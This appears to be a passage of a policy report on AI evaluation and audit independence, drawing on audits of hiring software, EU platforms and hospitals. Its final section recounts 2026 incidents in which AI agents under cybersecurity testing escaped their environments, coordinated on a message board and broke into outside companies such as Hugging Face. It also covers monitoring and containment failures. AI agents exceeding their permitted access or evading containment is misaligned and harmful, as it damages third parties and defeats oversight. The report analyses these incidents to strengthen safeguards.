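The same result sounds much better as a share of all 500 hospitals, because 123 is only about 25% of them. The government calculates its official "rate of disparity" this way, using every hospital in the sample. That works for estimating how many accredited hospitals have an undetected problem, but the 78% is the relevant figure for a patient who wants to know whether accreditors catch serious problems.

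Some of the gap may not be the accreditor's fault. A hospital can change in two months, and state inspectors may judge the same fault more harshly. The comparison also counts only the faults the accreditor missed, not those the state inspectors missed. But over the years, many of the faults found in these comparisons have been in the building and its fire protection, and those rarely appear within a few weeks.

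The government also needs to be able to act on what it finds. In 2004 the Medicare agency could not withdraw the Joint Commission's special legal status, however many problems the Commission missed. Congress ended that status in 2008. The agency has since tried sending government inspectors to watch an accreditor's team at work. This spares the hospital a second inspection and removes the 60-day gap, but the team will probably be more careful while it is being watched.

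### What AI evaluators need from developers

Evaluators of unreleased AI models need access as much as money. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's two auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators feel they must be careful if they want developers to invite them again. She asked what they were leaving out of their reports as a result.

The non-profit METR shows that an evaluator can still depend on AI companies when they pay it no fee. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free computing when it uses their products, so it earns no fee for reviewing OpenAI's work. But METR says that the free computing and its access to non-public models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. It also says that it shares a research centre with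 some AI companies' staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with such staff.

METR deserves credit for publishing all this, because many assessors in other industries don't disclose similar ties. The ties are also hard to avoid. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an American non-profit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluation, pointed out that people with the right expertise have usually crossed paths during their careers.

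Developers can also weaken an evaluation by allowing too little time for it, even if they don't influence its conclusions. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before its public release. It got four days and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this.

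A result can mislead even if nobody bribes the assessor or falsifies a reading. If SecureBio had found nothing alarming in four days, it could have reported that honestly and still have missed something it would have found in twenty days.

### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI have said they are expanding their work with outside evaluators, after AI systems behaved in ways their developers did not expect. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. NPR describes this as the first arrangement of its kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in a similar one.

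Embedding evaluators could solve much of the access problem. An evaluator who works in the building can see how a decision developed and ask the engineer who made it, instead of testing a finished model for a few days. But Accenture also does business with another part of Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies. If its evaluators reported that those tools were unsafe, they could hurt their own firm's sales. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this conflict.

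On the other hand, Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, while a small evaluator might not be. That helps only if Accenture's managers judge the evaluators by the quality of their work, not by the value of the whole relationship with Anthropic. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American law restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. A similar rule for AI would probably force Accenture to choose between the two jobs.

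On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord that President Trump presented at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

The accord is voluntary, but it usefully makes outside assessment a normal expectation for six large companies, and a company that dropped its auditor would be under pressure to explain why. Still, the promise of an independent auditor guarantees little by itself. Gujarat's factories had auditors who were independent on paper and backed by a court order.

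### Would a common fund help?

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for companies investing between $19 billion and $100 billion. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualified as an assessor and approve the methods. Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooled payment, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

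The plan copies two parts of the Gujarat reform, so the developer would no longer choose the assessor or pay it directly. It would also give evaluators a steadier income than philanthropy, which Koivula and Tlaie call unpredictable. The sums are small for companies of this size.

The fund would not guarantee access, since a developer could pay its share on time and still give the fund's chosen evaluator only four days. The fund would need contracts that set the time and access in advance, with a penalty for breaking them. Companies could also leave. If contributions were voluntary, the fund's managers would know that a harsh report might drive away a contributor, so the conflict of interest would have moved from the evaluator to the fund. This worry is more pressing because Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, start the fund and supply its first money.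 A government levy would remove the worry about companies leaving, but legislators would have to agree to one.

Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms could measure the same pollutants. If only two teams can competently test a model for a particular biological risk, choosing between them by lottery does little to prevent favouritism. A fund could still stop the developer from picking the friendlier team.

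### Would rotation help?

Koivula and Tlaie would also make assessors move on after a set period with one company. The evidence suggests a modest benefit at most. In the factory audits, returning auditors reported only 4% fewer violations. Gujarat's old rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a plant, and the reports were still badly wrong. Rotation may have little effect on an auditor's incentives, since a firm that has to leave one client will want a reputation for leniency to attract the next.

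Rotation also has drawbacks. Managers at several auditing firms told Short and colleagues that sending the same people back saves time, because they already know the site. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when the work is complex and they need time to learn a client's business. The same surely applies to AI developers, whose internal tools and safety procedures take months to understand.

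Short and colleagues recommend rotating individual auditors, but not necessarily the firm. That seems the better choice for AI too. An evaluator could replace a third of an embedded team each year, so that the team always included both people who knew the company well and people new to it.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues recommend a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, turned out to have earned large consulting fees from Enron. The board is a private non-profit corporation supervised by the federal financial regulator. It decides who may audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, investigates auditors and can fine them. The AI version would also be a non-profit, and the government would have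 to approve its standards.

Listed companies in the United States still choose and pay their own auditors, as they did before the PCAOB was created. The board's inspectors review the files of selected audits and look for conclusions that the work does not support. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for most of these inspections.

In about 46% of the audits reviewed in the board's 2023 inspections, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the figure overstates the problem across all audits, and it doesn't mean that 46% of the accounts were wrong. But it shows that licensed and well-paid professionals still skip necessary work more than two decades after a famous scandal.

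Checking auditors may improve their work. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux tested this by comparing foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those in countries that refused to allow inspections, which at the time included China. Auditors who were open to inspection were more likely than those who were not to warn that a client might go out of business or had serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries differed in other ways too, but the finding fits the tentative result from Gujarat that auditors are more accurate when they expect somebody to check their work.

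Auditors can also try to cheat on inspections. Several people at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the firm's audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly by recruiting from the board's staff, and used the lists to review those files in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI oversight body would recruit from the same small field as the evaluators, so it would need to guard its inspection list and limit staff moves between itself and the evaluators.

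An overseer of AI auditors would also need evidence to inspect. It could require each evaluator to keep its test records and ask a second team to repeat a random share of the tests on the same version of the model. The developer would have to preserve that version and give the second team access, and government backing would matter most in securing this cooperation.

### Can developers keep paying?

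There is a reasonable case that audits can be useful even when the audited party chooses and pays the auditor. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly, and many of those markets produce audits that people find useful. The factory study suggests that changing the payer alone makes a small difference. The ordinary market can also reward honest auditors. In separate research, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat.

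A paying client may also cooperate better. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. A developer that chose its evaluator because it wanted to know the result might share information that a regulator wouldn't think to ask for.

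The strongest evidence against leaving things as they are comes from credit ratings, where the seller of a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared agencies paid by bond sellers with agencies paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the seller-paid agency had more business at stake. The agencies were large American firms with reputations to protect, so concern for reputation evidently does not always outweigh the wish to keep a customer.

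Safeguards therefore have to address the developer's power to reward and punish an evaluator. A fixed fee removes the reward for one clean report, but not the hope of a second contract. SB 813 approximates a fixed fee by banning payment that depends on the result. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter that goes further. They want evaluators to have full editorial control over their reports and to disclose conflicts of interest, and they want developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. This last request would work somewhat like Gujarat's repeat measurements, since an evaluator would be less willing to overlook a problem that another group might publish.

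Developers could also make it harder to drop an evaluator quietly. When an American listed company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. The auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI developer could accept the same rule by contract now, while still paying the evaluator.

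## What have required AI audits and voluntary certificates produced so far?

Laws that require outside audits have exposed failings in hiring software and online platforms, but the evidence doesn't yet show that they have reduced harm. New York City's law on hiring software in effect lets employers decide whether it applies to them, and most of those that researchers checked had published no audit results. Auditors of large platforms in the European Union report many breaches, though they often decline to judge matters that regulators are investigating. Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI risks, are too new for a convincing test of their effects.

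### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

Local Law 144 covers employers in New York City that use certain automated tools to choose among applicants. They must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The audit required by Local Law 144 consists mostly of comparing selection rates. If a tool accepts 50% of men and 40% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, federal officials treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum. It also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability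 and Back* (2024).

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched 391 employers' websites in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a motivated job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York, 14 had published an audit.

These low figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight needs no audit and can lawfully publish nothing, even if it uses the same software as a company that must be audited. Outsiders can't see how recruiters weigh a score, so they can't tell an exempt company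 from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That is a change in practice, but nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software were fairer.

Employers that commission an audit have a reason to hide a bad result. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, or employers may have published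 only the flattering results.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law by November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, and these covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. So the law did bring some possible discrimination into the open. (This fits with the much lower figure from Wright and colleagues, who counted single ratios. One audit can contain dozens.)

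Missing data make many of the ratios hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the calculation. Suppose 50 more women applied in the example above without stating their sex. The published ratio would still be 0.8. If the tool rejected all 50, it would have accepted 40 of 150 women, or 27%, and the true ratio would be 0.53. If it accepted all 50, the true ratio would be 1.2.

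Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes the worst case for each group, which is very unlikely to be true of all of them. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest.

Some audits barely examined the tool. The rules let an auditor use test data when there are too few real applicants, and about one report in six did so. At least one audit used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, which cannot show how the tool treats people. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others can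 check the results.

New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the state comptroller's review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In the published audits of 32 companies, city officials had identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential ones. The city relied on complaints to find offenders, yet three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

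The gap between one problem and 17 resembles the gap state inspectors found when they revisited accredited hospitals. The city has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It will interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate, so officials would no longer depend on what a company chooses to post.

Nobody can say whether the law has reduced discrimination. Researchers would need to know which employers use these tools and how applicants fared before the audits began, and the law doesn't provide either piece of information.

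### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is much clearer about who needs an audit. Article 37 covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated because they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor rates the company's compliance with each obligation, such as labelling advertisements or handling complaints, as positive, positive with comments, or negative, and recommends fixes for any shortcomings. The company publishes both the audit and its response. According to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), the audits answer a long-standing doubt about whether platforms' own figures are reliable and complete.

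The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds. The 2024 counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| Auditors' opinions | 2024 (19 services) | 2025 (23 services) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
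| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

Auditors whom the platforms had chosen and paid publicly gave most of them an overall negative result. A company can get that result by failing a single obligation, so it doesn't necessarily mean widespread failure. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a paid auditor will always please the client.

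Results for some individual obligations improved, in some cases by a lot. The Act requires platforms to keep a public archive of the advertisements they show, and negative opinions on that duty fell from about 63% to 19%. On recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees, they fell from between 13% and 25% to zero. But results got worse in other areas. Negative opinions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision.

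Platforms probably fixed some things because of the audits, but these figures can't show how many. Four of the services in the 2025 figures were new to the audits, so the two columns describe different groups. The percentages for single obligations also leave out cases where the auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG sells these audits, including to some of these companies, which gives it a reason to report progress. But it also says there is little evidence on whether the corrections to content moderation will last.

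A third round of reports came out at the end of 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe such documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and their publication built an AI search tool to help people read them.

### What the platforms' auditors left out

The Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook's lowest threshold for suspension was seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block in the country concerned. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, considers this surprisingly lenient. EY, which audited Facebook, reported the company's definition without saying whether it was a reasonable reading of the law. Under its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, EY would not offer legal interpretations.

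In places, EY checked Facebook against the company's own standard. ISO/IEC 42001 audits work similarly, because the developer sets the level of risk it will accept. But EY's audit did make Facebook's definition public, so campaigners and regulators can now challenge it.

Holznagel also found little sign that the auditors had tested the services in depth, for example by submitting many complaints and timing the replies. EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated that they gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms, which is like auditing an AI developer without forming a view of its models. This is a serious omission because recommender systems are a likely source of several of the harms the Act is meant to reduce.

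The largest gaps concern the Act's broadest duty, to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as harm to elections or public health. For *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risk, and seldom whether its assessment was right. When they recommended a change, it was usually a clearer policy or better records.

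Auditors also tended to reach no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was investigating, although these are where an audit is most needed. EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, explaining that the Commission might hold contrary evidence that EY had not seen. An auditor should admit when important evidence may be missing, but Holznagel argues that the Act contains no exemption for obligations under investigation, and EY said that Facebook had cooperated fully.

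By contrast, FTI Consulting, which audited X, judged whether X had met its duties on systemic risks even though the Commission was investigating the matter. It gave the only negative opinions on those duties in the first round. FTI found, for instance, that X had not properly examined how its recommender system and advertising affected the risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law meant. For the second round, X hired another firm, BDO, which reached no conclusion on the matters under investigation.

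X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and only one other platform of the original 19 did so. But X went from a critical opinion on systemic risk to no opinion without having to fix what FTI had criticised. A rule requiring companies to explain a change of auditor, like the one for American listed companies, would have been useful.

Regulators have had more success getting platforms to change. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions. Meta has since made binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Users will reach the reporting form in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and can attach evidence to an appeal once the changes are made. Facebook's first audit had reached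 no conclusion on either the reporting tool or the complaints system.

The campaign group Liberties compared the platforms' first and second reports on systemic risks and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. Liberties had made recommendations after the first reports, so it was partly judging whether platforms had followed its advice.

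In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under these rules, according to The National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. The audits will cover the service that people in Europe use, not the training of the model behind it.

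### Do certificates go with fewer incidents?

It is too early to know what ISO/IEC 42001 certification has produced, because the standard dates only from December 2023. If managers say in a survey that certification improved their governance, nobody can check their answers against what happened, because AI has no national count of incidents like the injury figures used in the best workplace study.

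To get Cyber Essentials, a security certificate that the British government launched in 2014, an organisation must put five basic protections in place, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. In 2015 researchers at Lancaster University assessed how these protections would work in small firms' networks against 200 known weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. The protections fully or partly dealt with nearly all of them. This is good evidence that the protections work when organisations apply them, but it doesn't show that certificate holders keep applying them all year.

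The British government also says that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The difference is probably due in part to a selection effect, since a firm that adopts Cyber Essentials is also more likely to back up its files and train its staff.

A simple count of breaches could instead understate any benefit of ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. Companies that hold these credentials tend to be large technology firms with valuable data, so more people attack them, and they may also notice more of the attacks that succeed. They could therefore report more breaches than other companies even if the credential had made them safer.

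A certificate or report also means little if nobody did the work behind it. In March 2026 an anonymous article accused Delve, an American start-up that automates compliance, of supplying customers with ready-made evidence of tests and board meetings that had not taken place. Delve denied misleading anyone and said that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the final reports. The accusation is not proof, but it does point to a weakness in SOC 2. A customer who reads the description of a test can't easily tell whether anyone ran it.

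Large firms have broken audit rules too. Albert reports that Britain's regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X. We can't tell from these cases how common false reports are, because only exposed ones become known.

### Illinois's audits of frontier developers

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The main duties in the law, SB 315, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The yearly audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets those conditions, whichever is later.

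Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and governs its own internal use of them. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer is following its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are any material gaps. The developer must publish a summary of the audit.

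As in Facebook's audit, the developer writes much of the standard that the auditor applies, so a developer that promised little could get an excellent report. But the law makes it harder to lower the standard quietly. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that a developer must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, a company can drop a control through a document that the public never sees.

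The law also sets competence and conflict-of-interest requirements for the auditor, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must run an anonymous channel for staff to report concerns and give their directors a quarterly summary. An auditor could learn a lot about decoupling by comparing those reports with the official procedures.

A bad audit leads to a penalty only if the state's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, decides that the failing was a violation and acts on it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest developer the audits cover, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The published audit summary may worry developers more than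 the fine, because customers, insurers and people suing the company can read it.

### Is a legal duty better than a voluntary audit?

Matt O'Shaughnessy warns that legal duties invite minimum compliance. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, sees a similar risk in voluntary testing. She told Jefferson Public Radio that a company may test its models to reassure the public without sincerely trying to find problems, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this.

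New York offers evidence for both. Many employers did the minimum or less, as O'Shaughnessy would expect. But some software vendors published audits even though the law doesn't cover them, and at least one used its audit to claim that its screening features were free of bias. The public version of that audit omitted the number of applicants in each group.

The European audits suggest that a legal duty has a clear advantage over voluntary assessment because companies must publish bad results. A company that fails a voluntary assessment can keep the result private, so the public sees only certificates. Under the Digital Services Act, 16 of the first 19 platforms had to publish a negative overall opinion. X could replace its auditor, but could not skip the audit or withdraw the report FTI had already written.

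The law did not make most of those auditors investigate in depth, which would require someone to check their work. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality, which would encourage more thorough reviews.

Illinois has avoided New York's biggest loophole because computing power and revenue are much easier to measure than how heavily a recruiter relies on a score. But it has not stopped companies from helping to write the standard for their own audit.

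## Would accreditation have prevented the AI testing failures of 2026?

Accreditation could probably have prevented most of the incidents at Irregular, a testing firm whose environments accidentally gave models from four AI developers access to the internet. But assessors would have had to try out the environments as well as read the paperwork. OpenAI's models escaped from a separate environment, which the company ran itself, through software flaws that nobody knew about and that an assessor would probably have missed. However, OpenAI staff saw warning signs more than six weeks before the models broke into another company, so a stricter rule on stopping tests might have prevented the break-in.

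In each case, the developer wanted to know how well a model could break into computer systems. The model was supposed to attack practice targets in a closed environment, but it reached real ones.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI ran these tests in its own research environment, so it alone was responsible for containment. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents under test broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier chances to stop them:

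- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a security test, but the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI took the service offline and began fixing the flaws it had found. The leaders responsible for the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating.
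- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its security tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and the company worked out the next day that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI had a better alarm, software that reads models' written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but did not use it on these tests. It ran the software mostly during training and when its staff used AI to write code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI refined its monitoring with hindsight while investigating.

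Three outsiders also investigated, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excludes the warnings in May and June, which would interest an accreditor most. Most of what outsiders know about those warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, though the dates it published reflect badly on the company.

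### The tests at Irregular

The incidents at Irregular had a simpler cause. Internet access was on when it should have been off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two firms. Anthropic's instructions told the model it had no internet access, and neither firm knew this was false.

Anthropic discovered its own incidents only because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations and began searching the records of 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, and it told Irregular on 27 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

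The first search missed some records. According to Anthropic's later assessment, staff came across them in August while collecting files for METR and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. Preparing for an outside review therefore helped to uncover an incident before the review had formally begun.

| Tests | Who ran the environment | What went wrong | How long it went unnoticed | Who found it |
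|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | OpenAI | Unknown software flaws, and warnings that did not lead staff to stop the tests | Nine days from the break-in until OpenAI made the connection | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in; OpenAI traced it to its tests |
| Anthropic, from April | Irregular | Internet access left on by mistake | Up to about three months | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, January | Irregular | The same | About seven months | Anthropic |
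| Google, May | Irregular | The same | About two months | Accounts differ |
| Meta | Irregular | The same | Not established | Irregular told Meta |
| OpenAI, a separate incident | Irregular | The same | Not established | An outside tester, by OpenAI's account |

Accounts differ on how Google learned of the incidents in its case. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular informed Google at the end of July, while The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports Google's statement that it detected the incidents that month. The difference matters to an accreditor because, if Google learned of them only from Irregular, its own monitoring had missed them.

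Irregular's account also needs checking. Its post *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which a fictional company shared its name with a real website. But Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. Irregular may mean that they shared an underlying fault, but a customer would need to confirm that before trusting the repair. Outside experts also criticised the post, including Zack Korman, who runs a cybersecurity company and told The Record that it was "full of excuses".

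Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions during a test. Checking that the model's internet connection was closed would not have helped, because the institute had deliberately given it access for the test.

### What certificates did they hold?

None of these testers could have held the accreditations that CREST and Singapore designed for firms testing AI products, because the two schemes did not open until August and October. Irregular could have sought accreditation as a testing laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025. It has not been established whether it did, or which other certificates, if any, Irregular or Meta held at the time.

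Of the other three developers, Anthropic had its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, OpenAI advertised ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 for its products, and Google held several certificates. It is not known whether any of these credentials covered the environments where these tests ran.

These incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether accreditation works. They show that a company with a well-known certificate can still have a serious failure, but outsiders don't know whether the certifier examined the part that failed.

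The incidents do show how easily a safety programme can miss an important area. In April, before anyone had found them, Anthropic began a company-wide security drive. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Yet Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". An outside assessor could have asked for a list of every place where unreleased models run, including sites run by contractors, and compared it with what the drive covered.

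### Which requirements would have helped?

A requirement to check the test environment would have helped most at Irregular. Before each test, someone could have tried to open an outside website from the test machine. ISO/IEC 17025 already requires a laboratory to control conditions that could affect its results. Internet access is such a condition, because a model that has it is not taking the test the developer intended. The rule is mainly meant to protect results, for example by keeping dust out of a water sample, but here it would also help protect outsiders from the test.

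OpenAI's environment would probably have passed the same check. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the environment, and the agents then found flaws that even the software's makers didn't know about. An accreditor would have had to require much more, such as a second barrier that holds when the first fails.

Before starting work, an accredited laboratory has to settle any difference between what the customer wants and what the laboratory will do. This rule would have addressed the misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. Irregular says that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, so the question of whether to allow it should have come up often. A one-page form stating whether the connection was on, signed by both firms, would have been enough to reveal the disagreement. It might not have revealed the fault if both firms had stated that the connection was off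 without testing it.

Time pressure makes such steps easy to skip. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to return results from thousands of runs. If its accreditation depended on doing the checks, it would have a good reason to tell an impatient customer to wait.

Change control means checking again whenever something important changes. Irregular checked whether the name it made up for a fictional company was already in use, but missed a little-known website. Even a perfect check would have gone out of date, since people register new names every day. Irregular now says it needs to repeat the check before each run.

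OpenAI's restart on 7 July was a bigger change-control failure. The company had spent two days repairing a service that agents had taken over, and then resumed testing. An accreditor could have required evidence that the repaired environment would contain the agents, including an attempt to break out of it. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. OpenAI's agents found a new way out in only about a day, so a trial like this might well have found that route first.

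The design of the test also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the Hugging Face incident. Agents that couldn't find a legitimate solution kept looking for other ones. A laboratory that had to validate its method would have had to show that every task could be solved. It could still have included tasks that no model had solved yet, because a test of rapidly improving models needs hard questions.

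ISO/IEC 17025's rules on faulty work apply most clearly to the alert of 27 June. They require a laboratory to decide in advance who can halt work that has gone wrong and who can let it resume. OpenAI's responders knew that agents in a test were exchanging messages and using a service to reach other parts of the network, but the staff on call let the run continue. A rule that any test must stop when an agent crosses its boundary would have ended that run. It would have prevented the July break-in only if the people who stopped the run had also passed on what they knew, because the same problem had already appeared in May and word of it had not reached the leaders who needed to know.

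### Would reporting rules have helped?

OpenAI's disclosure led to the discovery of incidents at several other companies. It prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic then alerted Irregular, which notified the relevant developers in late July, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. This sequence is the strongest argument for making incident reporting a condition of accreditation. If OpenAI had reported its May warning to a shared body, Anthropic might have started looking nearly two months earlier.

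Organisations can't report an incident they have not recognised. OpenAI's leaders did not understand the May warning, and Anthropic did not know it had anything to report. A reporting rule would have needed a low and specific threshold, such as any unauthorised internet access by a model under test, even if it harmed no one.

A rule could have made more difference to disclosure once companies knew about the incidents. Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. It had considered disclosure unnecessary because the model stopped before going further. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. By contrast, METR (2026) voluntarily described two attacks on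 its own systems, although it believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information.

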